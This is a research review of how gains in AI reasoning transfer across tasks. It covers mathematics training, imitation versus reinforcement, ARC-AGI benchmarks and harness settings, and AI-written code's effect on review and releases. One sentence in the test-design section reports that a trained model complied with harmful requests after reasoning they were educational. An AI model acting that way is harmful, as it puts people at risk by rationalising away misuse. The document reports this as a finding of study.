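How well training on mathematics transfers may depend on the subject. To examine this, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, GURU, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. It has 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and tables. They took 3,000 problems from each subject and trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 models (7 and 32 billion parameters) on each set and on all six combined.

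Models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other subjects, but improved at logic, simulation and tables mainly after training on those kinds of problems. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice in reasoning drew out that knowledge. Even in mathematics and code, training on other subjects helped more on easier tests than on hard ones such as the AIME.

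Part of the evidence comes from giving the models many tries. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of solving it at least once in 64 tries. On the AIME, the smaller original model caught up with its trained version at 64 tries, which suggests that training had mostly made existing ability more reliable. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from a list of clues who lives in which house, the trained models kept their lead, so training had probably taught them something new.

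Results on zebra puzzles also show how narrow a gain in mathematics can be. A 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers trained mainly on mathematics scored 80.8 on a standard mathematics test and 1.0 on the puzzles. The model of the same size trained on all of GURU scored 77.3 on the mathematics test and 39.4 on the puzzles.

Training on harder problems can also carry over less to other tasks. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on difficult mathematics instead of a mixture, its AIME score rose from 15.8 to 21.7, but its score on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, fell from 82.3 to 73.1. A developer who looked only at the mathematics scores would have chosen the harder problems.

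The same year, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested models on law, finance and medicine as well as technical subjects. Across 18 existing models, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.87 points on subjects like those in training and lowered it by 3.19 points elsewhere. They then trained separate copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-based subjects, after removing any overlap with the tests. Training on mathematics improved results in code and vice versa, but neither helped with the knowledge-based subjects. Training on knowledge-based subjects did improve results in mathematics and code.

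The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, so it may have lacked the knowledge of law or medicine needed to benefit from better reasoning. Still, the result fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that performance in mathematics and code improves with many kinds of training. Improvement in these subjects is therefore poor evidence that a model has improved at less familiar or less structured work.

### Is imitation really worse?

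By late 2025, many researchers believed that reinforcement learning teaches general skills while imitation teaches memorised patterns. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence on both sides. Two experiments from 2026 suggest that earlier comparisons of the two methods were unfair to imitation.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained the same Qwen3-14B-Base model on 20,480 worked mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, they found the same weak transfer as Huan and colleagues. They then continued for eight passes. Scores in several other subjects fell at first, then recovered and ended higher than they started. Coding rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. Early in training, the model wrote very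 long answers that kept exploring unproductive ideas, and it became more concise as it improved.

They also tried solutions from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. These raised the science score to 53.0%, although the game contains no science. The solutions showed a model trying an approach, checking it and starting again, and the gain may have come from learning this procedure. Smaller models given the same kind of data often copied the length of the solutions without improving. The quality of the solutions mattered too, and one lower-quality set of mathematics solutions cut the coding score to 20.4%.

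Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, examined how the comparison between reinforcement training and imitation is affected by the unequal amount of practice each provides. Their reinforcement training on mathematics gave a 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each problem and raised its average on 12 general reasoning tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Training the model to imitate one correct solution per problem did worse. Imitating about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as the model had produced during reinforcement training, nearly closed the gap. Adding about 98,000 wrong solutions, to match the total number of attempts, closed it completely. The wrong solutions may have helped because many of their steps were sound.

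So gains from imitation can transfer about as well as gains from reinforcement if the model gets enough suitable examples. But the best examples in this experiment came largely from the copy that had already learned by reinforcement, so imitation mostly passed on the results of reinforcement rather than replacing it.

### Gains that come from answering in the right form

Some apparent transfer comes from learning how to format answers, not from better reasoning. A grading program may check for the answer only in a particular place, so a model that puts it elsewhere gets no credit. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to find counterexamples improved from 13% to 65% on MATH-500, a test it hadn't trained for. But 42 of those 52 points came from the first stage of training, imitation, which taught it to present answers in the expected form.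 The paper attributes only the later gain, from reinforcement learning, to transfer.

The same problem probably affects the larger studies. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, random guessing scores about 10%. Hou and colleagues' original model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement copy 45.7%, and one of the imitation copies 1.1%. Ignorance alone would hardly put a model that far below chance, so this copy was probably giving answers that the grader couldn't read. Huan and colleagues' imitation copy scored 2.3% on a test of recognising invented facts. Some of the damage they attributed to imitation may therefore have been to the form of the answers.

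Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated errors of reasoning from errors of form. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each. In the copy trained on mathematics, most of the gain on MATH-500 came from fewer reasoning errors, which fell from 26.6% to 19.6% of answers. Errors of form fell from 1.8% to 0.6%.

Another copy of the model trained on ordinary chat requests. A separate model, trained on human preferences, scored its replies without a correct answer to compare them with.

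| Test | Before training | Mathematics practice | Chat practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 44.1 | 61.1 | 56.4 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Judging by the last column, most of the coding gain appears to come from reinforcement learning of almost any kind, rather than from mathematics in particular. On HumanEval the two copies differ by a single problem out of 164, though mathematics practice has a clearer advantage on the other coding test. Chat practice improved conversation far more than mathematics practice did. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' result that training on less structured work carries over to mathematics and code better than the reverse.

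### A transfer ratio

Researchers can summarise such results with a transfer ratio, which is the relative gain on another ability divided by the relative gain on the trained one. In this invented example, a developer trains a model on mathematics alone.

| Ability | Before | After | Relative gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 75 | +50% | |
| Coding | 40 | 44 | +10% | 0.2 |
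| Writing | 60 | 57 | −5% | −0.1 |

A fifth of the relative gain in mathematics carried over to coding, and writing got slightly worse. The average of the three scores would rise from 50 to about 59 and hide how unevenly they changed.

Huan and colleagues use a similar measure, but they average the relative gains over a group of tests before dividing, and multiply by 100. This makes the result sensitive to tests with low starting scores. The rise on ACPBench from 10.7 to 65.4 counts as a 511% gain, while a rise from 42.6 to 57.7 on a science test counts as 35%. When recalculated from the published scores, the index for other reasoning is 84 for reinforcement and 86 for imitation, though the paper gives 80 and 69. Without ACPBench, it drops to 15 for reinforcement and about zero for imitation, so that one test accounts for most of the apparent transfer and obscures the difference between the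 two methods.

The ratio can also mislead when the trained ability improves only slightly. If mathematics rose from 50 to 51 and coding from 40 to 42, the ratio would be 2.5, even though neither had changed much. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the ratio from mathematics to HumanEval is 3.6, but chat practice produced nearly the same coding gain. A ratio is therefore useful only alongside the original scores and a comparison group's results.

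### Designing a transfer test

The disagreements between these studies suggest what a better experiment would need. All the copies should start from the same base model, and each comparison group should rule out a different explanation. For a test of mathematics training, the groups could be:

| Training given to the copy | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| None | The total change |
| Brief practice in answer format | How much of the gain is presentation |
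| Reinforcement on mathematics | The effect under study |
| The same, with random rewards | Whether correct answers mattered |
| Reinforcement on chat requests | Whether mathematics mattered |
| Imitation of mathematics solutions | Whether the training method mattered |

Random rewards are a reasonable choice because, in studies cited by Cheng and colleagues, random or even wrong rewards substantially improved mathematics scores. The effect was strong in Qwen models and much weaker in others. Most of the experiments above used Qwen, so a new test should include at least one other family of models.

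Researchers would also have to decide whether to give both groups the same number of problems, the same number of solutions or the same amount of computing power, since they can rarely match all three. Reinforcement learning uses extra computing power to generate attempts, while imitation relies on solutions that also took resources to produce. For a developer, the fairest main comparison probably matches total computing power, and a second matches the number of solutions.

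The researchers should choose the test tasks before training. For mathematics, near tasks could be new contest problems and proofs, with coding and science further away, and contract review and editing further still. If they ran 20 independent tests on which training had no effect, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, they would have a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. They should also decide in advance when to test. Cheng and colleagues reported the version of each model with the best average on the test tasks, which can make transfer look better than it is. A single early test can make it look worse, and Ren and colleagues would have missed the recovery if they had relied on one.

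The researchers would check for contamination by searching the training problems for copies of the test questions, as Hu and colleagues did. They usually can't search all of the base model's original training data, so some tests should use questions written after the model's release. Otherwise, a brief round of training might only help the model reproduce answers that were already in that data.

Small differences in scores are often due to chance. With 200 coding problems, a rise from 40% to 44% is smaller than its standard error, which is about 4.9 points if the two results are independent. With 2,000 problems, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. Adding problems doesn't remove chance differences between training runs, so each group also needs several runs with different random starting conditions; the counterexample study used four.

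The tests should include things the model already does well, because a test of reasoning alone would not show whether the training had made them worse. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the training that improved coding and science also made the model more willing to help with harmful requests. It sometimes complied after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes.

Finally, at least some of the tasks should be whole jobs, which these studies didn't include. If mathematics training made a model better at checking its own work, the model might complete more data analyses from start to finish, even if the transfer ratio on a coding test was only 0.2.

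## ARC-AGI and the use of successor tests

Researchers can run a successor test on finished models, without the training that transfer experiments like those on mathematics require. They build a new test that calls for the same ability in a different form, then check whether models that improved on the old test also do well on the new one. If they don't, part of the earlier gain probably depended on the old form. The best-known example is the ARC-AGI series, where scores rose extremely fast in 2025 and 2026.

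### What the puzzles isolate

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. The puzzles use no language and require only basic ideas such as objects and geometry. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains that each puzzle is unique so that memorised answers won't help.

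ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required several steps of reasoning, and people took about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. In an invented puzzle of this style, each grid contains grey shapes with holes in them, and a key in one corner pairs one hole with red and two holes with blue. The solver must colour each shape according to the key and remove any shape that touches the edge. The test grid has a different key, so a solver who learned only that one hole means red gets it wrong.

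ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and acts by pressing a few keys or selecting cells, without being told the controls or the goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover how to move, how combat works and where the patrols will go next. Every game has at least six levels, and the later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

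The scoring changed too. If a human reference player finishes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, the AI's score for that level is

min(1, (h/a)²)

An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 therefore gets 1%. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Most people fall short of that standard. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, equivalent to finishing every level with about 1.44 times the reference number of actions.

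### Two rapid climbs

The table tracks some of the leading systems. The results in the last column come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal software.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | |
| March 2026 | Best at the ARC-AGI-3 launch | | about 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
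| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 81.2% |

The November figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. The ARC-AGI-2 figures from July onwards are in ARC Prize's *Results* table, and OpenAI's table also lists 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

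The models' launch scores were near zero because they failed to finish most levels, not just because the scoring formula is harsh. ARC Prize planned to stop an AI after five times the human number of actions, so any level it finished would earn at least (1/5)², or 4%. With that limit, a total of 0.5% means the model finished at most an eighth of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily, as they are in the scoring.

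### What the launch score showed

The ARC-AGI-2 gains may have been largely specific to its grids, and the foundation has some evidence for this. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt gave the grids as numbers and didn't mention ARC or say which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the correct code. The foundation believes leading models had trained on many similar puzzles, possibly generated automatically, and so had less to work out during the test. Knowing the colours doesn't prove this, since a model could learn the code from public discussion of the benchmark.

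Faisal reports that a small specialised model, with 76 million parameters and trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. GPT-5, a much larger general model, had scored about 10% in 2025, and the more powerful GPT-5 Pro about 18%. The models may have been tested on different puzzles, but a model with 76 million parameters has little general ability, so a system doesn't need much general ability to get a respectable ARC-AGI-2 score.

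The launch score is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because ARC-AGI-3 changed the abilities tested as well as the form of the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's previous annual report, lists exploration, planning, memory and goal acquisition among the new abilities the test would require. Suppose a game needs both rule-finding and exploration, and a model explores successfully only 5% of the time. Even a fully general gain in rule-finding, from 20% to 85%, would raise the model's success rate only from 1% to about 4%.

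The foundation also designs its benchmarks to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A test chosen to be hard for current systems will produce low scores at launch whether or not earlier gains were general.

A cleaner successor test would change one thing at a time. These invented scores compare an older and a newer model on four versions of the same puzzles.

| Version | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
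| Original grids | 20% | 80% |
| Same rules, new symbols | 20% | 76% |
| Solver chooses which examples to see | 15% | 60% |
| Solver must also discover the goal | 3% | 5% |

Here the gain remains when the symbols change, and most of it remains when the solver has to explore. It disappears when the solver has to discover the goal, so goal-finding would be the next ability to investigate. ARC-AGI-3 made all these changes at once, so its results can't show which one caused the loss.

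### What the later rise changed

Within six months, the best score on the Standard harness rose from about 0.5% to 62.7%, so the low launch score did not reflect a lasting barrier. In July, Alberto Romero noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that the benchmark would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued, which proved roughly right.

The ARC-AGI-2 gains were not necessarily general. In the November table, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7% and 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles, but 2.55% and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3's games. Some of that 70-point difference may come from the harness, but it is hard to believe that all of it does. Skill at the grids clearly isn't enough for the games, so developers whose models do well on the games must have added something else.

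The cause of Claude Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 is disputed. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan with less help. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. The article cites Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. Its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller there than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

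Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre. Witness is one person's benchmark and can't show what data Anthropic used, but it serves as a successor test better than ARC-AGI-3 could by July. Once developers know the new form, they can train for it, so the cleanest evidence comes from models they finished before the test appeared. Even the models tested at launch weren't entirely clean, because *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes three public games from a preview the year before.

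### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same private games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because the software let the model keep different information between moves.

A model playing one of these games reasons privately before each action. The Standard harness doesn't return that reasoning to the model on the next turn and keeps only the notes the model chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six levels of reasoning effort.

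| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from no reasoning to the maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the adapter. The ceiling at 100% explains part of this gap, but the gap also suggests that much of the reasoning in the Standard harness went into rediscovering what the model already knew.

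TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter without reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW admits it made the same mistake. The like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

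### Whether context management was the bottleneck

ARC Prize examined 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three recurring types of error, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, OpenAI looked at similar attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and blamed much of the confusion on the harness.

Besides discarding private reasoning, the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters to write out, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids, while long games run to hundreds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when reasoning was kept and compaction was turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it wrote about a sixth as much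 text.

Context management was Astra's bottleneck on this benchmark. At maximum effort, the adapter recovered 35.9 of the 37.3 missing points, leaving only 1.4 for any other repair to add. Running with the adapter also cost less, so extra computing can't explain the gain.

Lost context probably wasn't the main limit for Sol. The same kind of repair left Sol more than 60 points short, while Astra scored 55 points more than Sol with the same harness. These results suggest that lost context became the main limit only after the models had improved in other ways. They don't identify Sol's bottleneck, because a new model improves many abilities at once and the two comparisons use different games.

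Nor do these results separate the two settings. OpenAI's text gives scores for two of the four combinations.

| Sol on the public games | Oldest messages deleted | Older messages summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning discarded | 13.3% | Not given |
| Private reasoning kept | Not given | 38.3% |

An experiment would fill in the empty cells by running several models on the same games with the same limit on actions. It should also test a much longer context window without summaries, to show whether the model lacks room or benefits from having its history condensed. In another condition, the model could receive notes that a different model wrote about the same game. If those notes helped as much as the model's own reasoning, the weakness would be in deciding what to write down.

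### Model or software

ARC Prize originally held that a general intelligence shouldn't need outside help with a new task. A test with Duke University supports its caution about custom software. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness supplied a strategy for the first game that didn't transfer to the second.

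Context management is different because it contains nothing about the games. Chollet accepted this distinction in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result.

The repair still depends partly on the model. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so the Standard harness removes something they have learned to rely on. A model can also learn to manage with notes alone. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points in the Standard harness, although Astra reached 100% with its adapter. A system can still do well when old messages are deleted. Tufa Labs, which won an early prize in the 2026 competition, used a harness that keeps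 deleting the oldest ones. According to ARC Prize, the team credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model work with images, and found that hand-made tools hurt performance.

Researchers could run each company's model with each company's context manager to find out how much of the improvement comes from each. If one manager helped every model about equally, the improvement would come from the manager. If it helped only the models trained with it, the improvement would depend on the combination. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with an adapter, but this result can't separate the two effects because the model and adapter were again a matched pair.

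The question makes little practical difference to most customers. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex already retain their reasoning and summarise long conversations, so the adapter score is closer to what their users get, while the Standard score is better for comparing models. Neither score measures continual learning, since retaining information within one game doesn't improve a model's work a month later.

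### How much general progress the jumps represent

OpenAI says Astra has saturated ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize calls the result a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, and reports that in the adapter Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike most real situations, have fixed rules and definite goals. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

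The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale much like the general factor, shows no such step. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to its earlier rate.

Steady growth in the index is compatible with a sudden jump on one test. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve

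1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with ability. Suppose a model starts at 0.5% on a benchmark with a = 0.7, a value chosen for illustration. Four more index points, or about three months of progress, take it to 8%. Another four take it to 58%. The climb on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore have happened without any acceleration in general ability, although targeted training could have produced it as well.

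Computer use improved much less. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests an AI's ability to do tasks on a computer, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for Astra. If the scores are treated as success rates, the odds of success rose by a factor of 1.4, compared with about 20 on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness.

End-to-end success is a better measure of usefulness than partial credit. When tasks involve a chain of steps, a system can earn most of the partial credit and still complete a much smaller share of the tasks.

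Later models give another reason not to treat scores on the games as a measure of usefulness. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter and matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. After trying it for longer, he judged in *AI #197* that it was intelligent but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. This is one user's judgment, but it concerns everyday work, which the games don't test.

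## AI-written code and the limits that remained

The effects of a large gain in one AI ability are easiest to trace in programming, because software teams record the steps between writing code and releasing it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software. If writing code had been the main obstacle, software releases and AI research should also have sped up greatly. Most evidence shows smaller gains at these later steps.

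### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A coding benchmark usually counts a task as solved when the new code passes automatic tests. In a real project, a developer submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the shared code. METR (2026) compared these two standards on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects.

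Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that 68% acceptance rate as a full score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%.

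The adjusted acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke another part of the program or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed functional errors as well as style problems.

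METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their code after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the quality problems. Giving the models one round of reviewer comments would show how much of the gap remains. An earlier METR comparison used much larger changes, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

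It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates across the five models. When METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### How much time AI saves developers

AI slowed experienced open-source developers down in METR's first trial, though AI-written code that needs correcting can still save time. The trial ran from February to June 2025. Its 16 developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

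METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the original group and 4% less for the new one. Both confidence intervals extend to 9% more time, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

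This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each without AI and 4.5 hours with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 40. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

A survey avoids this problem but relies on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on how the question was worded.

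AI can speed up a task by more than it increases the value of the work, because it changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, although the project hardly needed one. Measured on that task alone, AI saved nearly a week, but without it the researcher wouldn't have built the dashboard.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined the seven respondents with the most extreme claims. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

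### The move to code review

Company records can show the effects of AI use over a longer period than a typical experiment covers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

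| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the earlier level, but AI didn't necessarily cause all of the increase. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. If a developer's output rose to 1.8 times its earlier level while those coworkers' output rose to 1.2 times, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.8/1.2, or 1.5.

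He and colleagues' main estimate was that using AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came with continued use. That later gain is harder to attribute to AI, because productive developers may also use AI more. Other methods gave average effects of adoption from about 14% to 42%.

The typical pull request got larger, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The researchers couldn't measure how much the added code was worth.

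The extra work then had to be reviewed. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgement become the bottleneck once AI makes code easy to write.

The figures in the table support this if the job includes reviewing code to the company's earlier standard. The number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level (3.1 × 21/39). If the company had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests, its reviewers could have handled only about 1.7 times the earlier volume. Instead, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32/11).

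The company changed how it reviewed code, so review did not stop it from merging more. Review had largely stopped limiting the number of merged pull requests, but it had become a much worse bottleneck if the goal was for a person to understand each change before it shipped.

Open-source projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the median gap between these and pull requests with such traces was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

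Findings also differ on whether AI-written changes take longer to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all the agents studied were merged faster on average than human ones, perhaps because the agents had narrower tasks. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Their comparison is the better guide to how much review a given change needs, although the AI-written changes may still have been more complex in ways the records didn't show.

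### Releases and downloads

Merged code helps users only once someone releases it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). If both increases applied to the same projects, each release would involve about 2.15 times as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3).

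Some explanations for the gap between coding and releases involve missing capabilities. AI-written code may need more rework, or the models may be poor at combining many changes into a working product. But a team that releases a new version every three months may be putting more into each one. People may also be using AI for code that was never going to become a product, like the researcher's dashboard.

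Weak demand is a more likely explanation for the downloads. Most people need only one program for editing photographs, and a flawless AI programmer that produced ten more wouldn't change that. Users may also take months to hear about new software or to replace what they have. Downloads would stay flat for these reasons even if the software were excellent, so none of them is a missing capability. Download counts also don't measure some benefits, such as fewer faults in a program that the same people keep using.

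Requests that users have already made would help separate these explanations, since the demand for them is known. If projects using AI delivered requested fixes much faster but downloads stayed flat, the limit would probably be demand or slow adoption. If the fixes took as long to arrive as before, the obstacle would lie between writing the code and releasing it.

### Research inside AI companies

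AI companies have plenty of demand for better research, so weak demand can't explain a small gain in research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Yet Anthropic reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in its research.

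These figures are compatible. Lines of code differ in how much they contribute to research, and people who can produce code easily will write more of it for less important purposes. Coding is also only part of the work, so by Amdahl's law the rest limits the overall gain.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do the rest. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers, ended similarly.

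Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors may be hard to persuade when an agent's answer to their own question differs from theirs. But the results suggest that engineering was not what held these agents back. They don't identify which other ability was missing, since an agent can go wrong in choosing experiments, interpreting the results or deciding when the evidence is good enough. Researchers could find out by letting a human expert make one of these decisions and leaving the others to the agent.

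### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Economists have tried to calculate how much such gaps slow research as a whole. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the size of the slowdown depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. The model represents the strength of the bottlenecks with an exponent θ, which works like the exponent in a power mean.

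Jones cites estimates of θ from hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median is about −1, which corresponds to the harmonic mean. The estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, so it is uncertain how well they apply to AI.

When θ = −1 and a laboratory divides a fixed budget in the best way, its rate of progress is proportional to

1 / (sum of √c over all tasks)²

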